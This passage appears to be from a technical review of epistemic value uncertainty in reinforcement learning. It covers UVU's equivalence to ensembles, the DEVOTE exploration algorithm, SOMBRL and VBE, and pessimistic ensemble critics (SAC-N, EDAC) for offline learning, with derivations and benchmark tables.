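Zanger and colleagues used neural networks on a longer chain to compare an ensemble of 128 Q-functions with a single UVU model that had 128 output heads. Each policy had a fixed probability, at most one half, of taking an untried action at each step. Both methods gave the highest uncertainty near the start of the chain, where a policy has the most chances left to stray from the data. For example, a policy with a 10% chance of straying at each step has an 88% chance of doing so within 20 steps. Both gave the lowest uncertainty near the end of the chain and for policies that almost always took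 the familiar action.

### The error of an infinitely wide network

The main theorem extends the proof that linked RND to one-step ensembles. It again uses the neural tangent kernel Θ(*x*, *x′*), the effect of a training step at one input on the output at another. Here an input consists of a state, an action and a policy encoding. Let *X* be the inputs in the dataset, *X′* the inputs one step later, and *r* the observed rewards. A network that starts as the function f₀ and trains by TD learning ends as

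$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)-K_x\big(f_0(X)-\gamma f_0(X')-r\big)$$

$$K_x=\Theta_{xX}\big(\Theta_{XX}-\gamma\,\Theta_{X'X}\big)^{-1}$$

The bracket in the first line is how much the starting function violates the Bellman equation on each transition. *K_x* determines how correcting those violations changes the output at *x*. It includes the term γΘ_{X′X} because a training step that changes the estimate for one input also shifts the TD targets. When γ is 0, the formula reduces to the one for networks that predict only the next reward.

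The members of an ensemble differ only in f₀, so their disagreement at *x* is the spread of

$$f_0(x)-K_x\big(f_0(X)-\gamma f_0(X')\big)$$

For UVU, replace f₀ by the starting function u₀ and *r* by the synthetic rewards *g*(*X*) − γ*g*(*X′*), then subtract *g*(*x*). The final error is

$$d(x)-K_x\big(d(X)-\gamma\,d(X')\big),\qquad d=u_0-g$$

This is the same expression with *d* in place of f₀. As with RND, *d* has twice the variance of f₀, so half the expected squared error equals the variance of the ensemble:

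$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u_\infty(x)-g(x))^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big[Q_\infty(x)\big]$$

With *M* heads on each network, half the average squared error has the same distribution as the variance estimated from an ensemble of *M* + 1 members. The typical relative error of this estimate is √(2/*M*), which is 100% for an ensemble of three, 24% for an ensemble of 35 and 6% for the 512 heads in the main UVU experiment. Extra heads add little computation because they share the lower layers, yet in an infinitely wide network they behave independently.

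The proof keeps the idealisations of the RND result: infinitely wide networks, trained to convergence in infinitely small steps on the whole of a fixed dataset. It adds three more:

- The policies stay fixed.
- The TD targets come from the current weights, whereas most deep agents use an older copy.
- TD learning is stable.

Stability can fail with a single transition. A training step raises the estimate at *x* in proportion to Θ(*x*, *x*) and the TD target in proportion to γΘ(*x′*, *x*). If these kernel values are 1 and 1.2 and γ is 0.9, the target rises by 1.08 for every 1 that the estimate rises, so the gap between them widens. TD learning has this problem in practice too, especially on fixed datasets. Zanger and colleagues reduce it by normalising the signals inside the network, which keeps a training step at one input from changing the estimate at the next input more than the estimate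 at the input itself. Their experiments depart from most of the other assumptions, since they use networks of ordinary width, random batches, older copies of the weights and policies that change during training.

The theorem also does not establish that the ensemble's variance is right. It equates UVU with an ensemble, so any fault in the ensemble's disagreement carries over to UVU.

### Rewards drop out of the variance

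The observed rewards appear in the formula for the trained network but not in the one for disagreement between ensemble members, because every member is trained on the same rewards. For a fixed policy, the rewards therefore shift the ensemble's mean without changing its variance. This kind of uncertainty measures how well the data cover the states and actions the policy will reach, not how much gaps in that coverage could affect the return.

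Suppose the rewards for *a* in the three-state chain had ranged from −100 to 100 instead of always being zero. A person would be much less sure what to expect from *b*, but the uncertainty from an infinitely wide ensemble or from UVU would be the same. The random starting functions set its scale. If all the rewards were 100 times larger, the estimated values would be too, but the standard deviations would not change. An optimistic or pessimistic agent would then need a new coefficient on the uncertainty, while an agent that only ranks options by their uncertainty would not be affected.

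In its idealised form, UVU also leaves out the uncertainty caused by noise in the data. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random. After a single try that gives 1, every ensemble member can fit that reward exactly, so their disagreement disappears even though the agent still knows little about the average reward. Similarly, suppose the agent has twice opened the door that leads to a treasure room a fifth of the time. If it found the empty room both times and knows that room well, the error at the door is zero. Randomised least-squares value iteration avoids this by adding noise to the stored rewards, which UVU does not do. Idealised UVU can therefore represent uncertainty from missing data, but not from having too few samples to average out chance. Real training stops short of a perfect fit, so further examples may still reduce the error gradually.

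Rewards can still affect the uncertainty indirectly, through the policy. An agent that takes the highest-valued action will plan to try *b* only if the estimated value of *b* is high enough. If it does not plan to try *b*, the uncertainty at s1 is zero. In networks of ordinary width, rewards can also shape which features an ensemble's members learn to detect, such as the ball in Breakout. UVU's *u* learns only from synthetic rewards, which depend on everything that changes a random network's output. An ensemble could therefore generalise in a way that suits the task better. The infinite-width theory rules out this difference by assumption.

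### Choosing which doors to look for

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU on GoToDoor, a grid world in which the agent stands in a room with one door on each wall. Each door has a different colour, chosen from six, and the task *z* names one colour. Opening the right door earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random place in the room. An episode lasts 50 steps, so the return is the number of times the agent opens the right door.

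The dataset came from a policy with a systematic weakness. A DQN agent chose the actions, with some random exploration, when the target door was on the south or west wall, but a fixed network with random weights chose them when the door was on the north or east wall. The agents under test learned from this dataset alone and tried to find the best policy for every task, so they had to depart from the recorded behaviour wherever it was poor.

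At the start of each test episode, the agent had to reject four of the six colours and then received one of the remaining two. Two colours had no door in the room, and two belonged to doors on the badly covered walls, so a perfect agent would keep the two colours on the south and west walls. Each agent rejected the four colours for which its preferred first action had the highest uncertainty, except for a baseline that rejected colours at random.

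UVU evaluated a policy that takes the highest-valued action, much as an ensemble with separate TD targets would. The agent trained one ordinary Q-network on the real rewards, then added each UVU head's error to that network's output. Each sum stood in for one ensemble member, and the head's TD target used the next action with the highest sum.

The table gives average returns in rooms of up to 5 by 5 and up to 10 by 10. The ensembles use Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions.

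| Method | Size 5 | Size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with propagation and priors | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU and the ensemble of 35 scored almost the same at both sizes, with overlapping 90% confidence intervals. UVU was slightly but clearly ahead at size 8 (8.03 against 7.92) and size 9 (7.29 against 7.03). The theory predicts no advantage for UVU except a less noisy estimate of the variance, which its 512 heads should give. In a separate test at size 10 with networks from 64 to 2,048 units wide, UVU's score varied with width much as the scores of DQN and the ensembles did. This is good evidence that UVU works at practical network sizes, but not that its errors equal an ensemble's variance at those sizes.

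Random rejection keeps a well-covered colour only a third of the time, yet it earned about half of UVU's return. If UVU's selection was close to perfect and colours without a door earn nothing, the badly covered tasks must have earned a return of about 6 at size 5. The Q-network had therefore learned to reach some of the doors in those tasks despite the poor data.

The test has two limitations. Each score is for the best policy that appeared during 100,000 training steps, and the experimenters could identify it only by trying the policies out. An agent that has only a fixed dataset could not do this, although every method had the same advantage. The agent also had to reject exactly four tasks, so it only needed to rank the tasks by uncertainty. The experiment therefore does not test whether the uncertainty estimates are the right size, which would matter for an agent that rejects any task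 whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit.

### How RND did worse than chance

A signal unrelated to the agent's success would score about the same as random rejection. RND scored lower at every room size, with the widest gap at size 6, where it earned 1.99 compared with 4.93 for random rejection. Selecting tasks by RND's errors must therefore have tended to keep those on which the agent did worse. The dataset covers most rooms and tasks, which explains why one-step novelty would fail to beat random rejection, but not why it would do worse.

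The way the data were collected probably explains this, though the experiments do not test it. A fixed random network is not trained to reach a goal and may repeat a few moves near its starting point. The tasks it handled would then fill the dataset with similar transitions from states like the first one. On the other two walls, the DQN agent soon left its first state, and each opened door sent it somewhere new, so its data were more varied. RND's error would be larger on these tasks, so the agent would reject the ones it could do. RND's error might also be no higher for colours without a door, because the predictor had been trained on every colour in other rooms.

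Training a second Q-function to add up RND's bonuses does not solve the problem on a fixed dataset. Zanger and colleagues show on their chain that the agent receives bonuses only for recorded transitions, so the novelty of the untried action never enters a TD target. Their remedy, called an intrinsic reward prior, adds the RND error to the second Q-function's output for every action, including actions missing from the dataset. The TD target for s2 in the three-state chain would then include the novelty of *b* in s3.

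The prior raised RND's return from 3.94 to 10.41 at size 5, which is 97% of the way from random rejection's return to UVU's. So in small rooms, almost any method that accounts for untried later actions does well. At size 10 the prior closed only about two-thirds of this gap. One possible reason is that the squared errors are always positive, so they add up along the path and never cancel. The second Q-function also multiplies them by γ at each step, whereas a variance should be multiplied by γ². If *b* has a variance of 1, this gives 0.49 at s1, twice the correct figure of 0.24.

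### What the saving amounts to

An ensemble of 35 requires training 35 networks, while UVU requires training two, *u* and the ordinary Q-network. With the layer sizes in the GoToDoor experiment, the ensemble has roughly 28 million trainable weights and UVU has roughly 2.7 million, more than a third of them in its 512 heads. The agent must also evaluate *g*, which needs no training. Zanger and colleagues timed 100,000 training steps for UVU and for ensembles of several sizes, and they report that UVU took substantially less time than the large ensembles.

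How much compute UVU saves depends on the kind of ensemble it is compared with. The ensemble members here were separate networks, whereas Bootstrapped DQN's heads originally shared their lower layers, which takes much less compute but makes the heads more alike. UVU's heads share layers too. The proof that this sharing does no harm holds only at infinite width, so the best evidence that 512 shared heads are diverse enough is their score in GoToDoor.

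### From coloured doors to other problems

Apart from the illustrative chain, the evidence comes from one family of small grid worlds, in which the agent receives 35 numbers that describe the whole room. The experiments include no images, continuous actions or exploration. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, 2026), a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, reports the same UVU experiments and adds no new ones.

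UVU could help with exploration because the error of one head is linked across states, as TD learning passes it back with its sign. An agent could divide that error by √2, to give it the spread of an ensemble member, add it to the Q-function and follow the result for a whole episode. On the 20-level tree, a head with a positive error at the top would then favour moving up at every level, whereas independent draws at each level explore no better than chance. But an exploring agent keeps changing its data and its policy, and the proof assumes that both are fixed. The error for an untried action might also shrink as *u* trains on similar states.

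UVU also needs an encoding of each policy. In GoToDoor, the six colours provide these encodings. To compare arbitrary policies, an agent would need a way to generate varied policies and encode each one for the network, which UVU does not supply. Zanger and colleagues suggest combining UVU with methods that learn such encodings without rewards.

Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues (2026), in *An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning*, extend the kernel analysis to TD learning with regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data too closely. They derive an upper confidence bound on the value function, which an exploring agent could use directly, and show that a neural network can estimate it. Regularisation is also the usual way to allow for noisy observations in ordinary kernel regression, so the extension may help in cases where one lucky reward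 removes all disagreement.

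## DEVOTE: value uncertainty in continuous control

UVU assumes that the data and policy are fixed, but both change as an exploring agent learns. In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues examined why value uncertainty helps some deep agents explore but not others. They found three faults: the networks' uncertainty shrinks in the gaps between their data, random priors disturb TD learning, and the networks stop adapting as the goal of exploration changes. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, combines a fix for each. It controls simulated robots through continuous actions, such as the force at each joint, without using a model of the environment.

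### One network with an index

DEVOTE represents uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which Osband, Wen and colleagues introduced in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). The network takes an extra input *z*, the epistemic index, which the agent draws at random. Each value of *z* gives one complete hypothesis about the function the network estimates, and the spread of the outputs across values of *z* represents the epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which *z* identifies one of the members.

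Osband and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A classifier gives each label a probability of 50%. If people really disagree about the drawing, two people's labels will match half the time. If everyone sees the same animal and the classifier has too little data to tell which, the labels will always match. An ordinary classifier gives the same output in both cases. An epistemic network's prediction stays at 50% for every *z* in the first case, but in the second it is "rabbit" for some values of *z* and "duck" for others. On a large set of photographs, a classifier with a small network of this kind added to it predicted combinations of labels better than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of them.

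The epistemic network in DEVOTE is the sum of a trained part *f* and a fixed random part *g*, which is a prior function:

$$e(x,z)=f_\theta(x,z)+g(x,z)$$

DEVOTE uses eight values of *z*, so it resembles an ensemble of eight members that share most of their weights.

### Confidence in the gaps

As in Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions, *f* learns to cancel *g* wherever there are data, and the uncertainty elsewhere depends on how far this cancellation spreads. Most earlier work used randomly initialised ReLU networks as priors. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that such networks were almost straight lines over the range they tested, and two points on a straight line determine every point between them. When they trained several models on three clusters of 50 points, a plain ensemble and an epistemic network with ReLU priors were both confident but wrong between the clusters.

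DEVOTE instead builds each prior from *m* random cosine waves, a construction known as random Fourier features:

$$g(x,z)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\big(\omega_{z,i}^{\top}x+\varphi_{z,i}\big)$$

The phases φ are random, and the frequencies ω come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/ℓ. The designer chooses the length scale ℓ, which sets how quickly the prior varies. The correlation between its values at two inputs a distance *d* apart is about

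$$\exp\big(-d^2/2\ell^2\big)$$

Conditioning an ideal Gaussian model on one noiseless observation of the function reduces the model's standard deviation one unit away to 80% of its original value with ℓ = 1, and to 13% with ℓ = 7.5.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tested the priors on eight standard regression datasets, holding out the middle third of the range of one input. They measured how often a model assigned higher uncertainty to a badly predicted point in the gap than to a familiar point, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The average was 84% for the best Fourier priors, 75% for ReLU priors and 73% for an ensemble trained on resampled data. But the ensemble's uncertainty correlated better with the size of the errors, averaging 0.30 compared with 0.18 for the same Fourier priors. The Fourier priors are therefore better at identifying where data are missing, which is what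 exploration mainly depends on, than at estimating how wrong a prediction is.

### The prior inside the TD target

If the epistemic network is a value function, the ordinary TD loss is

$$\Big(r+\gamma\,(f+g)(s',a',z)-(f+g)(s,a,z)\Big)^2$$

Since *g* is fixed, its two terms act like part of the reward. The trained part *f* in effect learns from

$$\tilde r=r+\gamma\,g(s',a',z)-g(s,a,z)$$

The added terms are UVU's synthetic reward with the opposite sign, so the correct *f* is the true value minus *g*. UVU trains a separate network on the synthetic reward, whereas here one network has to learn from the synthetic and real rewards together, and the synthetic reward can be much larger than the real one.

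For example, suppose successive inputs are half a unit apart and γ is 0.998, the value Diaz-Bone and colleagues use. The added terms then have a standard deviation of about 0.48 with ℓ = 1 and 0.07 with ℓ = 7.5. Even if the real reward is zero until the agent reaches a goal, *f* has to fit these fluctuations accurately, because any error enters the TD targets for earlier steps. A short length scale therefore preserves uncertainty between data points but makes values harder to learn.

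The remedy is to split *f* into three networks, so that the full value estimate is *q* + *h* + *c* + *g*, and to train each network on its own part of the loss:

$$\big(r+\gamma q(s',a')-q(s,a)\big)^2+\big((c+g)(s,a,z)\big)^2+\big(\gamma(g+c+h)(s',a',z)-h(s,a,z)\big)^2$$

- The base network *q* learns the average value from real rewards alone.
- The corrector *c* learns to cancel the prior. The residual *g* + *c* is close to zero for familiar states and actions and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones.
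- The look-ahead network *h* learns the discounted sum of the residuals that the policy will meet from the next step on.

The three errors sum to the ordinary TD error, up to a sign. Squaring that sum would add cross terms between the errors, which allow one network's error to offset another's. The split loss omits these cross terms. Diaz-Bone and colleagues show that, for fixed TD targets, networks that minimise every part of the split loss also minimise the ordinary loss.

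In the three-state chain, suppose the residual for the untried action *b* is 1 for half the indices and −1 for the other half. If the policy takes *b* and γ is 0.7, *h* learns ±0.7 in s2 and ±0.49 in s1. The standard deviation at s1 is then 0.49, which is correct.

To test the split loss, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a half-trained policy, trained only the critics, and compared their predictions with the returns the policy earned from chosen starting states. In a task with a pole on a moving cart, ordinary TD learning gave similar uncertainty everywhere. The split loss gave low uncertainty in states the policy often visited and high uncertainty elsewhere, and its uncertainty tracked the value errors better. On Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the split loss did better on both measures at length scales of 2.5 or more, but not consistently at shorter ones. Both methods still predicted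 values poorly in parts of the rarely visited regions.

### A goal that keeps moving

As the corrector cancels the prior in one region, the remaining novelty lies elsewhere, so *h* and the exploration policy have to keep changing. Deep networks often become less able to adapt as training goes on, a problem called loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) describes its precise cause as unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) has since derived two mechanisms from the way data and TD targets shift during training: gradients shrink, and the network loses the ability to adjust its outputs at different inputs separately.

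Diaz-Bone and colleagues studied the problem in a U-shaped maze without rewards, where the agent has to explore one arm and then turn to the other. Without any remedy, a growing share of the units in the policy network became dormant, meaning that their average activity was at most 5% of the average for their layer. The agent eventually stopped reaching new places. DEVOTE counters this with soft resets, which move the weights part of the way towards a new random starting point θ₀:

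$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\lambda)\,\theta+\lambda\,\theta_0$$

The main experiments apply resets with λ = 0.5 every 250,000 steps. The resets apply only to *h* and the exploration policy, so *q* keeps what it has learned about rewards.

Stronger resets led to much better coverage of the maze. Removing dormant units does not fully explain this, because a moderate reset strength removed nearly all of them and the agent still explored too little. Resets also change the policy at random, which might itself help exploration, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

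A fixed reset schedule may not be the best one. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that networks lose most plasticity very early in training and lose less after each successive reset. That would favour frequent resets at first and fewer later, although frequent resets may be needed for longer if the exploration goal keeps moving. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of random exploration noise in a policy's actions also significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

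### One actor for reward, one for exploration

With continuous actions, an agent cannot compare the value of every possible action. It trains a policy network, called an actor, to produce actions that the critic values highly. DEVOTE trains two. The exploitation actor maximises *q*, the estimated task value. The exploration actor collects all the data and maximises an optimistic value:

$$\frac{q(s,a)}{S}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(|g+c|+h\big)(s,a,z)\Big]$$

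Both actors also keep soft actor-critic's entropy term, which encourages varied actions. *S* is a running estimate of the width of the range that contains most task values, and it is never less than 1. β is 1 in every environment. The TD target for *q* uses the exploitation actor's next action, because *q* should estimate the value of pursuing the reward. The target for *h* uses the exploration actor's next action.

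The final version also replaces the residual in the TD target for *h* with its absolute value:

$$\gamma\,\big(|g+c|+h\big)(s',a',z)$$

Absolute residuals are never negative, so the average prediction over *z* measures how much novelty lies ahead. With signed residuals, positive and negative predictions would roughly cancel in that average, and the agent would have to use their spread instead. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that absolute residuals gave a more stable signal and better exploration.

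Setting β to 1 still gives exploration a lot of weight. With a discount factor of 0.998, future residuals that average only 0.002 per step add up to 1, about the full range of the rescaled task values.

### Five environments

Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four other agents, with five runs per result. Soft actor-critic (SAC) explores only by varying its actions. The other three add RND bonuses, Thompson sampling with prior functions, or a signal from SOMBRL, a model-based method. All the agents share a basic algorithm and common settings.

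The first three environments in the table have no reward, so the measure is coverage, the share of possible positions or speeds that the agent reaches at least once. For the last two, the measure is return.

| Environment | State | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea | Cell in a 50-by-50 grid | 500,000 | DEVOTE matched the best of the others |
| Spiral maze | 2 numbers | 5 million | DEVOTE was best; Thompson sampling also did well, but RND failed |
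| Cheetah | 17 numbers | 5 million | DEVOTE was best; RND and SOMBRL beat SAC |
| AntMaze | 31 numbers | 40 million | DEVOTE was best; of the others, only RND solved the task |
| PickAndPlace | 27 numbers | 40 million | DEVOTE was best; RND explored less than SAC |

In AntMaze and PickAndPlace, the agent learns a useful skill from a frequent small reward, but pursuing that reward can then leave it stuck short of the goal. The four-legged robot in AntMaze earns reward for moving towards the goal, but a wall blocks the direct route. In PickAndPlace, a robot arm earns reward for lifting a cube, but must also move it about 70 centimetres sideways to reach the target. Holding the cube up for a whole episode earns at most 250, while reaching the target earns 1,250. DEVOTE learned the skill and then found the goal earlier than the other agents.

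The study plots coverage and return as curves, which show which agent did better more clearly than by how much. Thompson sampling may have done poorly in Deep Sea because the test allowed only 10,000 episodes. In Vashishtha's experiment, an ensemble with prior functions needed 5,210 episodes on a 20-by-20 grid. If that number grows as *N*³, as Osband and colleagues had found, a 50-by-50 grid would take about 80,000 episodes.

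Diaz-Bone and colleagues also removed each component of DEVOTE in turn. The split loss improved coverage in all three reward-free environments. Soft resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the edge of the explored area keeps moving. On Cheetah, the Fourier prior and the way residuals pass backwards mattered more. The prior made little difference in Deep Sea, where each cell has its own input and almost any random function can distinguish them.

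The length scale strongly affected coverage in the other two environments. Of the four values tested, 1 was best in the spiral maze and 7.5 on Cheetah. Diaz-Bone and colleagues suggest that a rapidly varying prior is harder to cancel when states have more dimensions. That does not explain why they also chose 1 for PickAndPlace, which has more dimensions than Cheetah. They selected the length scale for each environment using preliminary runs, which an agent facing a new task would not have.

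Fourier priors also rely on nearby inputs being similar, which is reasonable for positions and speeds but not for raw image pixels. Diaz-Bone and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They did not test DEVOTE on image-based tasks, and they offer no guarantees about how accurate the uncertainty estimates are or how efficiently the agent explores.

### Uncertain value or reachable novelty

DEVOTE's exploration bonus does not depend on the reward, because the corrector learns only from the prior and *h* only adds up the residuals. For a fixed policy, the variance of an idealised ensemble does not depend on the reward either. But with signed residuals, each index still gives a consistent hypothesis about the whole value function. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel along a path, as they would in a return, whereas absolute residuals can only accumulate.

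Summing absolute residuals, like summing novelty bonuses, overstates the uncertainty of a long path when the errors at different steps are independent. DEVOTE therefore favours long paths through new states more than value uncertainty alone would justify. The effect is smaller when neighbouring residuals are strongly correlated, as they are with a long length scale.

The bonus is therefore better described as reachable novelty than as uncertainty about task value. Diaz-Bone and colleagues point out that RND's error has the same form as DEVOTE's residual, because both consist of a fixed random function plus a network trained to cancel it. But RND's intrinsic value function learns from bonuses the agent has already received, whereas DEVOTE's TD target includes the residual for the next action the exploration actor would take, even if the agent has never tried it. In the three-state chain, the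 novelty of *b* can therefore propagate to s1 before the agent has taken *b*. Zanger and colleagues' intrinsic reward prior gave RND the same ability on a fixed dataset.

The experiments do not show whether uncertainty about task value would guide exploration better than novelty does. Three environments have no reward, so they can only test the search for novelty. In the other two, the goal lies somewhere the agent has not yet been, so novelty is a good guide. A more demanding test would include a large region that is new but the agent could already recognise as worthless. The fixed-policy experiments did compare uncertainty with value errors, but they used signed residuals rather than the absolute residuals that guide the final agent.

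### A guarantee for summed novelty

Novelty can still stand in for value uncertainty if the agent gives it enough weight. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, prove this for an agent that learns a model of its environment. SOMBRL, short for Scalable and Optimistic Model-Based RL, plans with its average model and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big]$$

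σ is the model's epistemic uncertainty about the next state. If rewards have a known upper limit, a wrong prediction of the next state can change the return by only a limited amount. A large enough λ therefore makes the total at least as high as the policy's true return, with high probability. The chosen policy has the highest total, so its total is also at least as high as the best policy's true return. The agent therefore loses at most the gap between the chosen policy's total and its true return, and this gap shrinks as the model becomes more certain about the paths the agent takes. For many kinds of smooth environments, the agent's average loss per episode falls towards zero.

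The proof requires well-calibrated uncertainty. In practice, an automatic method from *MaxInfoRL* (2024) sets λ instead of the formula in the theory. *MaxInfoRL* adds a similar bonus to agents that do not plan with a model, but it still trains an ensemble of models to calculate the bonus.

Sukhija and colleagues tested SOMBRL on a real remote-controlled car that had to drift into a parking space. The car learned the manoeuvre in 20 attempts. Without the bonus, training succeeded in one run out of five, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was. On tasks with images, the bonus usually made little difference, but it helped on the Atari game Venture, where the same agent scored nothing without it.

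The version that Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared with DEVOTE used the model only to calculate bonuses. Unlike the original, it did not train the policy on imagined experience, so the comparison is between two exploration signals rather than two complete agents.

### Other optimistic critics

The method most similar to DEVOTE is Value Bonuses with Ensemble Errors (VBE), from *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026). VBE trains an ensemble on the same kind of synthetic reward as UVU and adds the largest absolute error in the ensemble to the estimated value. Like DEVOTE's bonus, this error can be high for an action the agent has never tried. VBE trains one ensemble member per step, so it needs about twice as many updates as an ordinary agent. It outperformed Bootstrapped DQN and RND on several small exploration tasks.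 Wahab and colleagues also ran it on Atari games, on which DEVOTE has not been tested.

VBE takes the absolute value only at the end, so errors can cancel along the path. It also evaluates the policy that follows the estimated task values, not the exploration policy. In the three-state chain, if the task policy takes *a* in s3, VBE's error at s1 falls to zero as training converges, and the agent gets no bonus for going towards *b*. DEVOTE evaluates the exploration actor, which would take *b*, so the bonus at s1 remains.

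Optimism is only one reason for recent progress in continuous control. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski et al., 2024) combined it with much larger critics and strong regularisation. The resulting agent outperformed the leading methods across 40 tasks and was the first model-free agent to learn near-optimal policies for simulated dogs and humanoids. DEVOTE follows this agent in dropping SAC's use of the lower of two critics' estimates. This change is unlikely to explain DEVOTE's lead, since the agents compared with it share its basic algorithm.

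The right amount of optimism can also change during training. The method in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) learns separate levels of caution or optimism for its TD targets and its policy, while DEVOTE keeps β at 1. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a separate exploration policy, for tasks with safety limits. The exploration policy is optimistic about both reward and safety costs, so the agent may try actions that turn out to be unsafe.

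Researchers have also begun to use value uncertainty in training language models. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and gave it a bonus for disagreement among the heads of its critic. With 16 heads, its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 46.5% to 48.6%. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used an epistemic neural network to choose which pairs of answers to compare. With simulated human judgments, their method needed less than a tenth of the comparisons that standard training did, although part of the gain came from updating the model continuously. Their network estimates uncertainty about the reward for a single answer, and they suggest extending it to value functions for longer conversations and for agents.

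## Pessimistic critics: learning from a fixed dataset

DEVOTE adds uncertainty to its value estimates because the agent can test them by acting in the environment. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn a better policy from a fixed dataset of transitions, often collected by a policy of mixed quality. Since it can't gather new data to check its value estimates, most offline methods that estimate uncertainty subtract it from them.

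### Errors that no experience corrects

Suppose a state has ten actions that the dataset doesn't cover. Each is truly worth 0, and the critic's errors for them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the policy takes the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate averages 1.54. TD learning then uses it in the target for the previous state. If every later state adds the same error, the overestimate grows to 1.54/(1 − γ), or 154 at a discount factor γ of 0.99.

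An offline agent can't discover errors in an action's estimated value because it never tries the action, as An, Moon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. They ran ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) on 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark. The datasets come from three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert. SAC averaged 16.2, while a network that only imitated the recorded actions averaged 49.9.

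SAC did well on one dataset, the complete training history of a HalfCheetah agent that became an expert. It scored 86.8, higher than any of the offline methods. That history includes many bad actions and their consequences, so the critic probably had to extrapolate less.

### The lowest of N critics

SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. An and colleagues' first method, SAC-N, raises the number to *N* and changes nothing else. The TD target is

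$$y=r+\gamma\Big(\min_{j=1,\dots,N}Q_j(s',a')-\beta\log\pi(a'\mid s')\Big)$$

The last term, as usual in SAC, encourages varied actions. All the critics learn from this same target, and the policy also maximises the lowest of their estimates.

Taking the minimum penalises disagreement. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. If both are draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, half the gap averages σ/√π, or 0.56σ. For larger ensembles, An and colleagues use the approximation

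$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_j Q_j\Big]\approx m-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma$$

where *m* is the mean and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The penalty is about 1.5σ for ten critics and 3.0σ for 500.

Suppose the critics' estimates have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for a recorded action, and a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for an unrecorded one. With two critics, the expected minimum is 9.9 for the recorded action and 11.2 for the unrecorded one, so the agent prefers the unrecorded action. With ten critics, the expected minimums are 9.8 and 9.7, so it prefers the recorded one. When An and colleagues trained ten critics on HalfCheetah data, the critics disagreed more about random actions than about recorded ones, and the gap between the penalties for the two kinds of action widened as they added critics.

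The table averages their scores over the three robots for each kind of dataset. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and "replay" data are an agent's training history up to the medium or expert level. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the strongest earlier method, lowers the values of actions that are not in the dataset without measuring uncertainty. EDAC is An and colleagues' second method.

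| Dataset | Imitation | SAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| Medium | 56.1 | 18.6 | 62.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Medium replay | 24.8 | 2.6 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Expert replay | 50.5 | 51.9 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
| Medium and expert | 62.7 | 10.3 | 100.3 | 111.3 | 110.6 |
| Expert | 102.7 | 0.2 | 104.4 | 107.6 | 110.7 |

SAC-N's advantage over CQL is largest on medium data, where the agent can improve most by departing from the recorded behaviour. On expert data, even imitation scores close to SAC-N. Extra critics did not help CQL in the same way. Its score on Hopper's medium data fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100.

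### Critics that slope the same way

The number of critics that SAC-N needed varied widely. An and colleagues used 10 for HalfCheetah, 20 for Walker2d (100 on its expert data), and 200 to 500 for Hopper. They traced the need for so many critics to the critics' gradients, which measure how each estimate changes with the action.

Suppose all the critics agree on the value of a recorded action *a*. If the agent moves a small distance *k* away from it in direction *w*, the variance of their estimates is about

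$$\mathrm{Var}\big[Q_j(s,a+kw)\big]\approx k^2\,w^{\top}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big]\,w$$

If the critics' gradients agree in some direction, the ensemble does not penalize the policy for moving that way. For example, suppose an action consists of two numbers, and two critics have gradients of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Raising the first number by 0.5 adds 0.4 to both estimates, so the minimum also rises by 0.4 and the policy moves in that direction. Adding critics makes it more likely that at least one slopes differently.

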